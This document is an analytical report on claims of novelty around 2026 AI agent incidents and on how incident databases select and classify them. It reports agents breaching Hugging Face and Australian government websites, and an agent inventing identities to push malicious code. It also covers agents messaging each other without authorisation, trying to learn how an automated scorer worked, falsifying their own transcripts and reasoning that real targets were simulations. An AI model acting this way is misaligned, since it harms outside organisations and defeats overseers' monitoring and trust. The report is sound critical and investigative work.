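A claim that something happened first is always provisional, because someone may find an older case in a log. The older case can correct the record only if someone kept the log, someone searches it, and the searcher is willing to publish an embarrassing result. A laboratory that never searches its logs has no such cases to report, so it may look safer than one that searches.

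Searching also changes the apparent trend. These cases seem to surge between July and September 2026 when plotted by publication date, but the events themselves began in April. Part of the surge is due to the Hugging Face news, which prompted people to look for cases. Christey and Martin had warned of the same effect in counts of software flaws.

Anthropic's figures are unusually useful because the company published how many runs it searched. It found six in 141,006, or one in 23,501, but that rate covers a large mix of tests and could be far higher in any one of them.

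### The UK institute's own incident

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a much higher rate for a single test, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, about 8 per cent. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off misuse filters. In the most serious case, an agent based on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

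AISI catalogued 19 actions in those 10 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that they were not separate incidents. A database could record one event, 10 or 19. AISI called the episode an incident but found no evidence of real-world harm, so it may be closer to a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

The institute's novelty claims were mostly about its own experience. It wrote that this was "the first time we have seen" such clear risks from autonomy and deception without specific prompting. It was also checking its past tests for similar behaviour, so it may yet find an earlier case.

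These events happened after the Hugging Face breach, so they cannot be precedents for it, but they do show that a widely reported incident may do little to change practice. When the first of these actions took place, four days after OpenAI's announcement, AISI was still running capable agents with open internet access and no live monitoring designed for the test. AISI acknowledged that it had not reconsidered this practice quickly enough as models improved.

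On the day of AISI's report, OpenAI disclosed another case. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), during a test by Irregular, OpenAI's models broke into a real website with the same name as the test's fictional company. The Opus 4.7 incident was very similar and also took place in an Irregular test, so an editor working from headlines could easily record the two as one event.

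### The breach in Australia

Transluce, a non-profit AI safety organisation, published three more cases on 23 September. *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that Transluce attributed two of them to OpenAI's agents. One involved Data USA, a free service that displays public statistics, and the other involved an Australian government website. In the third, agents targeted a digital library at the University of New Mexico, but Transluce could not tell whether they were OpenAI's.

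OpenAI was testing whether its agents could answer questions about Australia. When public sources did not contain the answers, the agents searched for private data and downloaded unpublished health statistics, but did not obtain patient data. Holmes reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to June, which places it before the breach OpenAI had called unprecedented.

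OpenAI apologised on 29 September. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company learned of the suspected breaches in mid-August and notified the Medicare agency, which runs Australia's public health insurance, on 10 September. Albanese complained that the only notice was an email to a generic government inbox. OpenAI said it had wanted to give a full account first, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

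The number of Australian incidents depends on the source. Early coverage focused on one health statistics website. Smalley and Greig listed a Medicare data portal, a New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department. They added a fourth case, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI had not considered that case serious enough to disclose because the activity "seemed consistent with public access".

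In its apology, OpenAI called the Australian breach "a new kind of cyber incident". In July it had described the Hugging Face intrusion as "a new kind of security incident". If both belong to the same new kind, the Australian breach is the earlier example.

The delay also left Australia's cyber defenders with incomplete information. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published advice prompted by the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's agents had entered Australian government websites about a month earlier, but OpenAI had not yet discovered this. The agency described "recent testing conducted by OpenAI that demonstrated advanced AI-enabled cyber exploitation techniques" and said that the models had "accessed" Hugging Face. This wording stays close to OpenAI's, and a reader who saw only the sentence about testing might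 take the incident for a successful demonstration.

### Warnings before July

The strongest evidence that someone could have been prepared for the July attack comes from OpenAI's own records. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that an agent used an exposed Hugging Face user credential on 13 May to look for a file it needed. On 26 May, other agents found six such credentials and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack, but its agents were already using other people's Hugging Face accounts seven weeks earlier.

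Around the same time, an internal team noticed cases of unauthorised internet access and an agent exchanging messages with other agents. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test but said the test did not need to stop. A more serious alert followed on 5 July. OpenAI made repairs, then resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Within days, agents were attacking Hugging Face.

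The July announcement may have been written without knowledge of all this. OpenAI says the leaders handling the 5 July alert did not understand the significance of the messages between agents. The company could therefore have used the word "unprecedented" sincerely and still been wrong about its own history. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

Outside testers had also seen the underlying behaviour. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a DeepLearning.AI article, cites an AISI finding from around the same time that all five advanced models it tested had tried to cheat in cyber tests, in 8 to 14 per cent of runs. About half of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating consisted of attacking a system other than the intended one.

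By August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) was instead calling the breach a "warning shot" for the company and the world. This is a weaker claim about the past than "unprecedented", but logs from Anthropic and OpenAI now show that there were earlier warnings.

### Two companies, two causes

For an incident database, a coder assigns each event to categories such as its cause. A coder working from the companies' July announcements would probably have assigned different causes to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents.

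OpenAI stressed capability. It wrote that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and that the main lesson was that security and safety must keep pace with advancing capabilities. It mentioned the need for better alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend) only as one item among several. Someone classifying the incident from this account might have recorded a highly capable model or a security flaw.

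Anthropic stressed the faulty test and judged the incident "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. The harness is the software and instructions around a model. Someone classifying the incident would have had good grounds to record it as human error.

Each company gained something from its account. OpenAI's account advertised the skill of its models. Anthropic's reputation depends heavily on well-behaved models, and a misconfigured test damages that reputation less than a misbehaving model would. Anthropic's explanation was also partly right, because Claude would probably not have attacked real companies if the test had been sealed off as planned.

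But Anthropic's own post contained evidence for a second cause. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real targets, but not why Opus 4.7 carried on when the internal research model stopped.

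Both companies later broadened their explanations:

| | July account | Cause a coder would probably have recorded | Later account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Advanced models tested with reduced safeguards | Model capability or a security flaw | Misaligned behaviour, missing safeguards and missed warnings |
| Anthropic | A test wrongly connected to the internet | Human error | Operational failure and two alignment problems |

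OpenAI's August post identified four patterns of misalignment: cheating to get rewards, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and adopting other agents' goals. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blamed a failure of operational security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. TechSpot explained that motivated reasoning here meant a model rationalising away evidence that its targets were real. Anthropic did not present both problems as new, noting that it had described them in documents about earlier models.

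In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The title of noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* is fair, but the article also says that Anthropic "retracts" its July view. On 31 August, Anthropic kept the operational failure as a cause and added the alignment problems. An incident coder who replaced the first cause with the second would leave out the operational failure.

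### Who or what went rogue?

Newspapers soon reported that the models had "gone rogue". The Philadelphia Inquirer's headline, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), attributed the idea to OpenAI, but the company's announcement had not used the word "rogue". The phrase then spread to cases it fitted less well. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* covered the AISI tests, although the article itself explained that the agents had not broken out and that AISI had given them internet access.

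Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who directs Yale's Digital Ethics Center, argued that such language moves responsibility from people to machines. Startmag's *Has OpenAI really lost control of its AI?* quotes his analogy of someone who loosens the lid of a food processor, runs it at full speed and then issues a solemn statement about the soup on the ceiling. "The blade did not conspire against you," he wrote. "It simply spun." He objected to "escaped", "gone rogue" and "hyper-focused". Only "hyper-focused" appears in OpenAI's announcement, so part of his complaint applies better to the press and to Anthropic, which wrote that OpenAI's models had "escaped".

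Luca De Biase, a journalist at the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, thought OpenAI's statement read like a product launch. He pointed out that an agent may leave a test environment because the agent is powerful or because the environment is weak, and that OpenAI had portrayed the event as proof of the agent's skill. He said the technology industry has long attracted attention by attributing human traits to machines.

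Later evidence largely supports them on responsibility. OpenAI had switched off safeguards it used in its products and had not run its monitoring of models' reasoning on these tests. It estimated that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. People also decided in June to let a test continue after an alert.

The food processor comparison is less convincing as an account of the cause. A blade spins the same way each time, but the agents did not all behave alike. OpenAI published messages in which some agents declined to join the attack, and one called it "clearly unethical". To explain that difference, an investigator has to examine both how the company trained its models and which safeguards it removed. OpenAI's staff are responsible for both, so "the model behaved badly" and "the company is to blame" can both be true.

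### Was it a publicity stunt?

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". If he had committed criminal hacking, he wrote, lawyers, not marketing staff, would have drafted his press release. Hutchins was criticizing how OpenAI told the story. A stronger claim is that OpenAI staged or invented the breach.

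The sequence of events is strong evidence against the stronger version of the claim, that OpenAI staged the breach for publicity. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, announced it without naming a culprit and called in law enforcement. OpenAI would have had to arrange a real crime against another company and wait for the victim to publicise it. Its August report then described months of missed warnings, which a company would be unlikely to include in a publicity campaign. OpenAI also paused some training and withdrew the model mainly responsible, at what it described as a significant cost.

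Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. The article disclosed that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI that also warns about powerful AI. Floridi wrote that a lot had happened "from an engineering perspective", and that this mattered more than the "ghost story".

None of this refutes Hutchins's criticism, because a real breach can still make good publicity. The July announcement also encouraged defenders to apply for access to OpenAI's models.

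### What outside investigators added

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's July announcement had not mentioned any communication between agents.

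The investigators also gave a different motive. OpenAI had said in July that the models broke in to obtain test solutions, and Platformer repeated the claim. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents could already produce the required answers. The agents' reasoning wrongly suggested that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, and the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how that scorer worked. OpenAI agreed in its August post that most of the agents had the correct answer, and added that the attack had not improved their scores.

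This changes the cause that someone carefully classifying the incident would record. Stealing answers is a familiar form of cheating, but trying to deceive the scorer is an attempt to defeat oversight. The test's design also contributed, because many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had looked for ways to alter the transcripts of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts examined contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. So even the investigators, who had logs that outsiders usually lack, did not have a fully accurate record.

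The investigators disclosed limits on their independence. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events in training in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators said any removal important to their conclusions was marked in the report. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", to read much of the material. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They also said they had been conscious of not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

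Even the main model has two names in these accounts. OpenAI calls it Internal Model 1, or IM1, while Wijk and colleagues call it the "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM. A reader who did not compare the descriptions could mistake these for two different models.

The Nightingale collective, a group with no access to OpenAI, began searching the public internet for traces of agents "in the wake of the Hugging Face attack", according to a passage Willison quoted. In early September it reported that thousands of agents, apparently OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. OpenAI had not disclosed this. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers saw signs that OpenAI employees had probably learned of the activity and shut the agents down, but this is still an inference.

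Within hours, another researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, was sharing further sites. He had given the group's data to his own AI agent and told it to look for similar traces, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Kobie's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* (2026) reported ten additional sites and noted that the activity resembled spam more than hacking. Counting each site as a breach would exaggerate the harm.

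The news reports added their own errors. Fortune (2026) dated the Hugging Face attack to August, a month after it happened. Kobie wrote that Anthropic's models had "escaped a testing sandbox too", but Anthropic had said Claude reached the internet through an open path and never deliberately tried to escape.

### The narrower first

Delangue's claim that this was the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent is wrong, because Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April. OpenAI's word "unprecedented" is also wrong if it means that no laboratory's models had broken into an outside organisation during a test before.

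*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* makes the more defensible claim that the breach was the first publicly documented case of a leading AI laboratory's own models breaching another company's systems. OpenAI published its account nine days before Anthropic did, and neither Anthropic's logs nor the Australian breach changes that order. Only an earlier publication could disprove the claim, so anyone who repeats it has to keep the words "publicly documented".

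The George Mason University brief describes the breach as the first documented case of a commercial agent escaping a controlled test and launching an unauthorised attack. The word "commercial" needs correcting, because the model that did most of the work was never for sale. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part and ran with fewer safeguards than customers' versions.

A claim about severity is also reasonable, because agents are not known to have gained such extensive access to another organisation's systems in any of the earlier cases described here. If the attack had been described as the most serious known case of its kind, readers would have known that less serious ones might exist.

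The summary of Hall's *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* describes the Australian breach as what "appears to be a first", with an OpenAI agent secretly getting into the government's "health care records". The breach might be the first known case of an agent entering a government's website without anyone choosing that target. The state-linked group that Anthropic reported in 2025 had also used an agent against government agencies, but people had chosen those targets. The word "records" is a larger problem, because many readers will take it to mean patients' files, when the agents had taken unpublished statistics.

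## How incident databases select and classify agent failures

Anyone who wants to count agent failures will probably start from a database. An editor or a language model has already decided which events to include, how to separate one event from the next, and what caused each one. These decisions can correct a misleading first account or preserve it.

### Four collections

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the time of the study, the database held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 84 per cent of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles they come across in their ordinary reading, though some set up alerts or run searches. Human editors then decide whether each article describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one.

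The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated process. Event Registry, a news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the groups that involve AI, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards. Another model writes the title, summary and details such as severity, using three articles from highly ranked outlets. The listed steps include no human review, and the OECD warns that it does not independently verify the articles.

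If three outlets rewrite one press release, the vote among articles counts all three. Two reporters who did not check whether an "attack" was real can therefore outvote one who established that it was only a demonstration.

AIAAIC (the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository) relies on human editors and accepts public submissions. It covers controversies as well as incidents, and it defines incidents to include events that only potentially cause harm. The Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues closed for analysis on 5 September 2026, is narrower in subject but draws on 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the other databases.

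| Collection | Source of entries | What one entry represents | Who assigns the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Articles and documents that contributors send in | One incident, or sometimes a cluster | Human editors, with some optional labels from language models |
| OECD monitor | News articles that software collects | One incident or hazard | Language models |
| AIAAIC | Public sources and submissions | One incident or controversy | Human editors |
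| Agent Incident Registry | 17 kinds of source | One event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability | One curator, with a second person checking |

When the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Mengesha and colleagues think the two databases draw on largely overlapping sources, so much of the gap must come from how each one is built. The monitor's daily yield is also unclear, since the OECD puts it at about 10 incidents or hazards in one place and 30 in another.

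The collections also differ in how they handle corrections, which usually arrive late. In the AI Incident Database, a contributor can submit a later article and an editor can attach it to the original incident, as happened with the sceptical coverage of GTG-1002. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and its model writes the summary when the event is first recorded. A later article will probably become a separate event, unless the model that compares new summaries with old ones matches it to the original. ESET corrected its PromptLock notice after eight days, and a correction that late can add to the count of events while leaving the original summary unchanged.

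AIAAIC's corrections presumably depend on its editors. The Agent Incident Registry never reassigns an identifier and keeps a history of corrections and of the duplicates its curator merged. Kumar and colleagues also plan a correction process independent of their employer, which sells security products for agents. That process was not yet running when they closed the dataset.

### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved, make a record that survives, and get that record to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident.

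Sudden, dramatic and novel events are the most likely to enter an incident database, especially if they plainly involve AI and the victims are well-off, outspoken and English-speaking. Slow or scattered harm in a place with few reporters is the least likely to be recorded. This conclusion is inferred from how the databases work, without measurements of the share of events that pass each stage of selection.

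Some evidence exists about individual filters. On detection, Sidhu and colleagues cite Yan and colleagues (2025), who found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents in generative AI cloud services. A company that relied only on its monitors would have missed those incidents. On disclosure, Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies and found one for 2023 and three for 2024. They concluded that companies report too little to determine the true number.

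To see how the filters combine, suppose that in one year retailers' agents cause 100 dramatic failures, such as emailing every customer's order history to all the other customers, and 10,000 routine ones, such as wrongly refusing a small refund.

| Filter | Dramatic failures that pass | Routine failures that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the harm | 95% | 50% |
| Somebody recognises the AI's part in it | 90% | 40% |
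| A record survives | 90% | 50% |
| The record reaches someone who reports it | 80% | 10% |
| The database picks up the report | 80% | 20% |
| The event fits the database's definition | 95% | 80% |
| **All six** | **47%** | **0.16%** |

Each percentage applies only to the failures that passed the previous filter, so the share that reaches the database is the product of all six. For the dramatic failures that is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.47. For the routine ones it is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.0016. The database therefore holds 47 dramatic failures and 16 routine ones, so routine failures are about a quarter of its entries even though they were 99 per cent of all failures. A dramatic failure is at most eight times as likely as a routine one to pass any single filter, but nearly 300 times as likely to pass all six.

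A novelty claim changes the fourth and fifth filters. Suppose security firms announce every refund failure that leaves a record as some kind of "first", and journalists cover most of the announcements. All those records then reach a reporter, and the database picks up 80 per cent of the reports. The overall rate for routine failures rises to 6.4 per cent, and the database gains 640 entries instead of 16, although the agents have made no more mistakes than before.

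A collection that favours novel incidents can still help an engineer decide which failures to test for. She needs one good example of each kind, and would learn very little from thousands of similar refused refunds. But the same collection can mislead anyone who uses it to judge which failures are common.

### Company research filed as events

Two entries in the OECD's monitor record no particular event. One concerns research by Rubrik, a data security vendor, on how quickly businesses are adopting AI agents. OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* classes it as a hazard. According to the machine-written reason, the article "does not report any actual harm or incident" and is a forecast, but the harm it describes could plausibly follow.

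The label is defensible under the OECD's definition, which lets a hazard be a "circumstance" as well as an event. But by that standard, nearly any vendor's warning about AI is a hazard. The Rubrik entry counts as much toward the total as a working attack on a product that thousands of businesses use.

The other entry records a statistic as an incident. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyber Attacks Surge Globally, Increasing Harm to Organizations* (2026) reports that organisations faced a record 1,968 cyberattacks a week in 2025, up 70 per cent since 2023. Its text does not name the source of these figures, but both appear in a press release that Check Point (2026), a security company, issued the same week. The OECD's summary also does not specify whether 1,968 is a total or an average per organisation. It is presumably an average, since it would be far too low for a worldwide total.

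The OECD's summary also changed the wording about cause. Check Point wrote that attacks had risen "as attackers increasingly leverage automation and AI", which could mean only that the two happened together. The OECD wrote that the rise was "driven by" attackers using AI. Check Point encouraged this reading by crediting AI, elsewhere in the release, with one of the fastest security shifts the industry had seen. But its figure covers cyberattacks in general, and Check Point doesn't say in the release what share used AI.

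The monitor's stated reason for the incident label is that the article "documents ongoing realized harm facilitated by AI". It is a mistake to treat a year of attacks on organisations around the world as one incident caused by AI, even though some of those attacks surely harmed people and some surely involved AI. In the monitor's count, that year carries the same weight as the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database. Any of those attacks that made the news may also have its own entry.

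Rubrik and Check Point both published research that helps sell security products. Rubrik's was classified as a hazard because it was about the future, and Check Point's as an incident because it was about the past year.

Two entries show that company research can enter the record this way, but they are too few to show how often it does. A researcher could estimate that by drawing a few hundred entries at random and counting how many rest on a single company's material. The OECD at least makes such a check possible by printing the model's reason beside each label. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes the database's classification tool, which also stores a short justification for every decision. The tool's developers admit that it still misclassifies some incidents.

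### One fraud, three causes

Sidhu and colleagues divide the schemes for labeling incidents in a database into those that classify why an incident happened and those that classify the harm it did. One scheme from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) records whether a person or an AI system caused the event, whether the cause was intentional, and when it arose. A scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology separates harm that has occurred from harm that may still occur. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes, on the principle that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Nobody has applied any of them to the whole database, so a chart based on one scheme leaves out part of the collection.

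The €40,000 payment that the food wholesaler's agent made to a thief shows how much can depend on who describes an event first. All three descriptions in this table are true.

| Who describes it | Description | Cause | Intentional? | Agent's independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The police | A thief hid instructions in an invoice | A person | Yes | Barely mentioned |
| A security firm | An AI agent sent €40,000 to a criminal | An AI system | No | High |
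| The agent's maker | The customer had switched off payment approval | A person | No | Whatever the customer chose |

An editor who had all three could record a chain of causes, but a model given three articles based on the security firm's announcement will probably record the AI system as the cause.

The line between incident and hazard can also shift. If the bank froze the payment before it left the account, the case would be a hazard under the OECD's definition, but the AI Incident Database would still accept it as near harm. If the bank recovered the money a week later, the harm was real but temporary, and a summary might not mention the recovery. The OECD's entry on the Replit deletion did not mention that the data was recovered.

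Autonomy labels are especially vulnerable to marketing claims. Kumar and colleagues tell coders to ignore the maker's advertising and classify an agent by the authority it exercised in the incident. They classify EchoLeak as an assistant case because the user had asked Copilot a question, and the Replit deletion as semi-autonomous because the agent issued several damaging commands within a task Lemkin had given it. Their example of full autonomy is a bot that chose and published posts in a continuous loop without human approval.

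Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 54 per cent of those involving fully autonomous systems caused real harm, against 8 per cent of those involving assistants. The two groups of cases entered the registry in different ways, so this nearly sevenfold gap does not measure how much more dangerous autonomy makes an agent. Most of the assistant cases are flaws that researchers reported before anyone exploited them, while more than half of the fully autonomous cases are real-world attacks or failures without an attacker. The registry also does not record how many systems of each kind are in use.

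Later research reuses these labels and stories, sometimes with less context than the databases had. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied how organisations respond to AI incidents, using 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. They represented each entry by a single media article. For GTG-1002, the result could depend on whether that article was sceptical.

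Popchanovska and colleagues also added a category called "Avoidance & Denial" because, they reasoned, defensive responses can prolong people's exposure to harm. That is often true, but a company that correctly disputes an inflated story might be placed in the same category as one that hides a real failure. They acknowledge this kind of limit, describing their data as a record of reported responses that they did not verify.

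### Required fields and explicit blanks

Every record in the Agent Incident Registry must have a web page that the team retrieved and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event or flaw. Kumar and colleagues put 52 leads without this support in a separate file and excluded them from all their statistics. Coders then fill in a fixed set of fields, including separate ones for who or what acted, how independently, how the event began, which safeguards were in place and whether a real party suffered a consequence. If the source lacks the information, they enter "unknown".

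In the wholesaler's case, this would avoid having to choose between three causes. The entry would record that the agent acted, that hidden text in an invoice triggered the action, that a real company lost money, and that somebody had switched off the approval step. If nobody had reported what happened to the approval step, that field would be blank, and a reader would know to ask about it.

For 390 of the 487 records, the sources did not reveal whether safeguards had worked, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record. An engineer trying to prevent a repeat would want these facts, but might not notice they were missing from a database that offers only a summary.

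The method is less useful when a vendor is the only source. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a quotation proves that somebody made a claim, not that every detail of it is true. They rate 457 records as high-confidence and 30, which rely on second-hand reports, as medium-confidence. The rating therefore depends largely on how close the source was to the event. By that standard, Sysdig's report on JadePuffer would presumably rank above a newspaper article that questioned it, even though Sysdig is the only witness to the damage.

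Coding JadePuffer from that report would still improve on the OECD's version, because the coder would have to enter "unknown" for the origin of the database password, which the OECD's summary attributes to the AI. But the entries for autonomy and harm would depend on Sysdig's own claims, and the tidy format might make them look better established than they are. None of the core fields records whether anyone without a stake has confirmed the account. Adding one would take little work, and the entry would often be "no" for the cases described here.

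A large share of the registry also depends on a few prolific people. Its biggest single source is Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, which reports flaws he found before criminals did. Removing its records cuts the group of 336 to 261 but leaves the number with real harm at 81, so their share rises from 24 to 31 per cent.

One curator assigned or settled all the initial labels, and the second person who checked them could see the curator's choices. Such a check catches slips but does not show whether two people working separately would have agreed. For 113 records, the curator marked it as debatable whether the agent was the one that acted. The share of agent actions that caused real harm ranges from 27 to 42 per cent, depending on how those cases are resolved.

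### A breach the law required someone to report

All four collections depend heavily on what people choose to publish. Mandatory reporting captures a different selection of events, and driverless cars are a rare case where the two can be compared. American rules require manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of cars with automated driving systems. Mengesha and colleagues found that these reports nearly doubled, from 526 in 2024 to 975 in 2025, while the volunteer-compiled AI Incident Database had four matching incidents in each year. The totals are not directly comparable, because one database entry can cover several crashes and many of the reported crashes only damaged property.

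The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation that suffers a personal data breach to notify its national regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Spain's regulator, the AEPD, received 518 notifications in June 2026. AEPD (2026) reports that 324 of them indicated low severity for the people affected and four indicated very high severity. Newspapers would have ignored most of the 324. But the public sees only totals like these and cannot look up individual cases to find out what went wrong.

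If a similar duty applied to the example of the refused refunds, and 90 per cent of the recorded failures reached a regulator, the regulator would receive 900 of the 10,000, compared with the 16 that reached the database. The law would still do little about failures that nobody noticed or that nobody connected with an AI system.

On 14 September 2026, Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, announced its first notification of a personal data breach involving an AI agent. In *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, deputy director Francisco Pérez Bes said the agent had reportedly looked for weaknesses in generic files and logged in successfully. It then searched the application by itself until it found a flaw that let it alter personal data and access invoices. He said the agent had used a well-known language model.

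Pérez Bes worded his account cautiously. All of his information came from the breached organisation, and the agency had not yet analysed it. He wrote that the attack "habría sido ejecutado" ("was reportedly carried out") through an AI agent, using a Spanish verb form that marks a statement as unconfirmed. He also wrote that a third party had apparently used the agent as an instrument, and that the use of a particular model did not mean the model or its maker's systems had been compromised.

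The regulator had established that an organisation had filed a notification and the notification's contents, but not that an agent carried out the attack or how much a person had directed it.

The press quickly turned the first notification of an attack into the first attack. The headline of *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado* (Vázquez Paredes, 2026) calls the case the first attack executed by an AI agent. El Imparcial's *Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado* makes the same claim and replaces "habría sido" with "ha sido", which presents an unconfirmed report as fact. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) keeps "allegedly" in the summary, and its headline is accurate if "first" applies only to reports that reached the Spanish regulator. *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous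 AI agent* (Markovic, 2026) translates the regulator's caveats at length but describes the agent as "acting on its own", without mentioning the third party who had used it.

The claim that this was "the first attack by an AI agent" is wrong, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier and criminals had used Anthropic's coding agent for extortion the year before. "First notification" is much better supported than most claims of novelty, because the regulator holds the complete list of notifications. It can still mislead, since an organisation can report an attack by an agent only if it knows an agent was involved. Some of the hundreds of breaches notified each month may have involved agents that nobody recognised.

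Pérez Bes wrote that the notification was not enough for the agency to establish a statistical trend, but was a significant sign that attacks supported by AI had "ceased to be a theoretical risk". Earlier cases had already shown this, with far more evidence than one unexamined notification.

The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor, which would bring in facts that someone has tested. The Spanish notification has not yet led to a decision. If the agency eventually finds that a person directed each step, it will do so long after the four-day window in which the monitor would have linked the finding to the first reports.

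## What lawmakers, companies and forecasters took from the record

A politician can cite an incident without having learned anything from it. A claim cannot have influenced a decision made before it. For a later decision, showing influence requires evidence that the decision would have been different without the claim.

### Congress and the espionage report

Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 influenced what Congress discussed. On 26 November 2025, 13 days after its publication, three Republican chairmen asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, and gave the report as a main reason. They summarised it carefully in their letter (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025), attributing the claim of a "first documented case" to Anthropic, keeping the word "tactical" beside the figure of 80–90 per cent, and mentioning that Claude had fabricated credentials. But they relied on a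 single source, since eleven of the letter's 12 footnotes appear to refer to Anthropic's report and the other cites a Wall Street Journal story about the same disclosure.

The House Committee on Homeland Security was less careful in its press release that day, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). The headline went on to call the operation "partially autonomous", but the text described an autonomous attack "against the U.S. company". The attackers had used Anthropic's product to break into other organisations, so Anthropic was not the victim.

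Some of the same confusion came up at the hearing on 17 December. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said in his opening statement that nobody had infiltrated the company. Representative Morgan Luttrell later asked whether the attackers were still "sleeping inside the program", and Graham had to explain again (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, hearing transcript, 2026).

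Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) changed Anthropic's claim about autonomy when they wrote to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, that Claude had executed 80 to 90 per cent of the operation "without any human involvement". Anthropic had estimated how much of the work Claude did, but had also said that people approved the main stages. The senators did attribute the claim that the attack was a "first" to Anthropic, in quotation marks. They also asked Cairncross whether his office knew of any similar cases, and an answer could have tested that claim. By contrast, Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) called the campaign the first documented case of an AI-orchestrated cyberattack without attributing the description to anyone.

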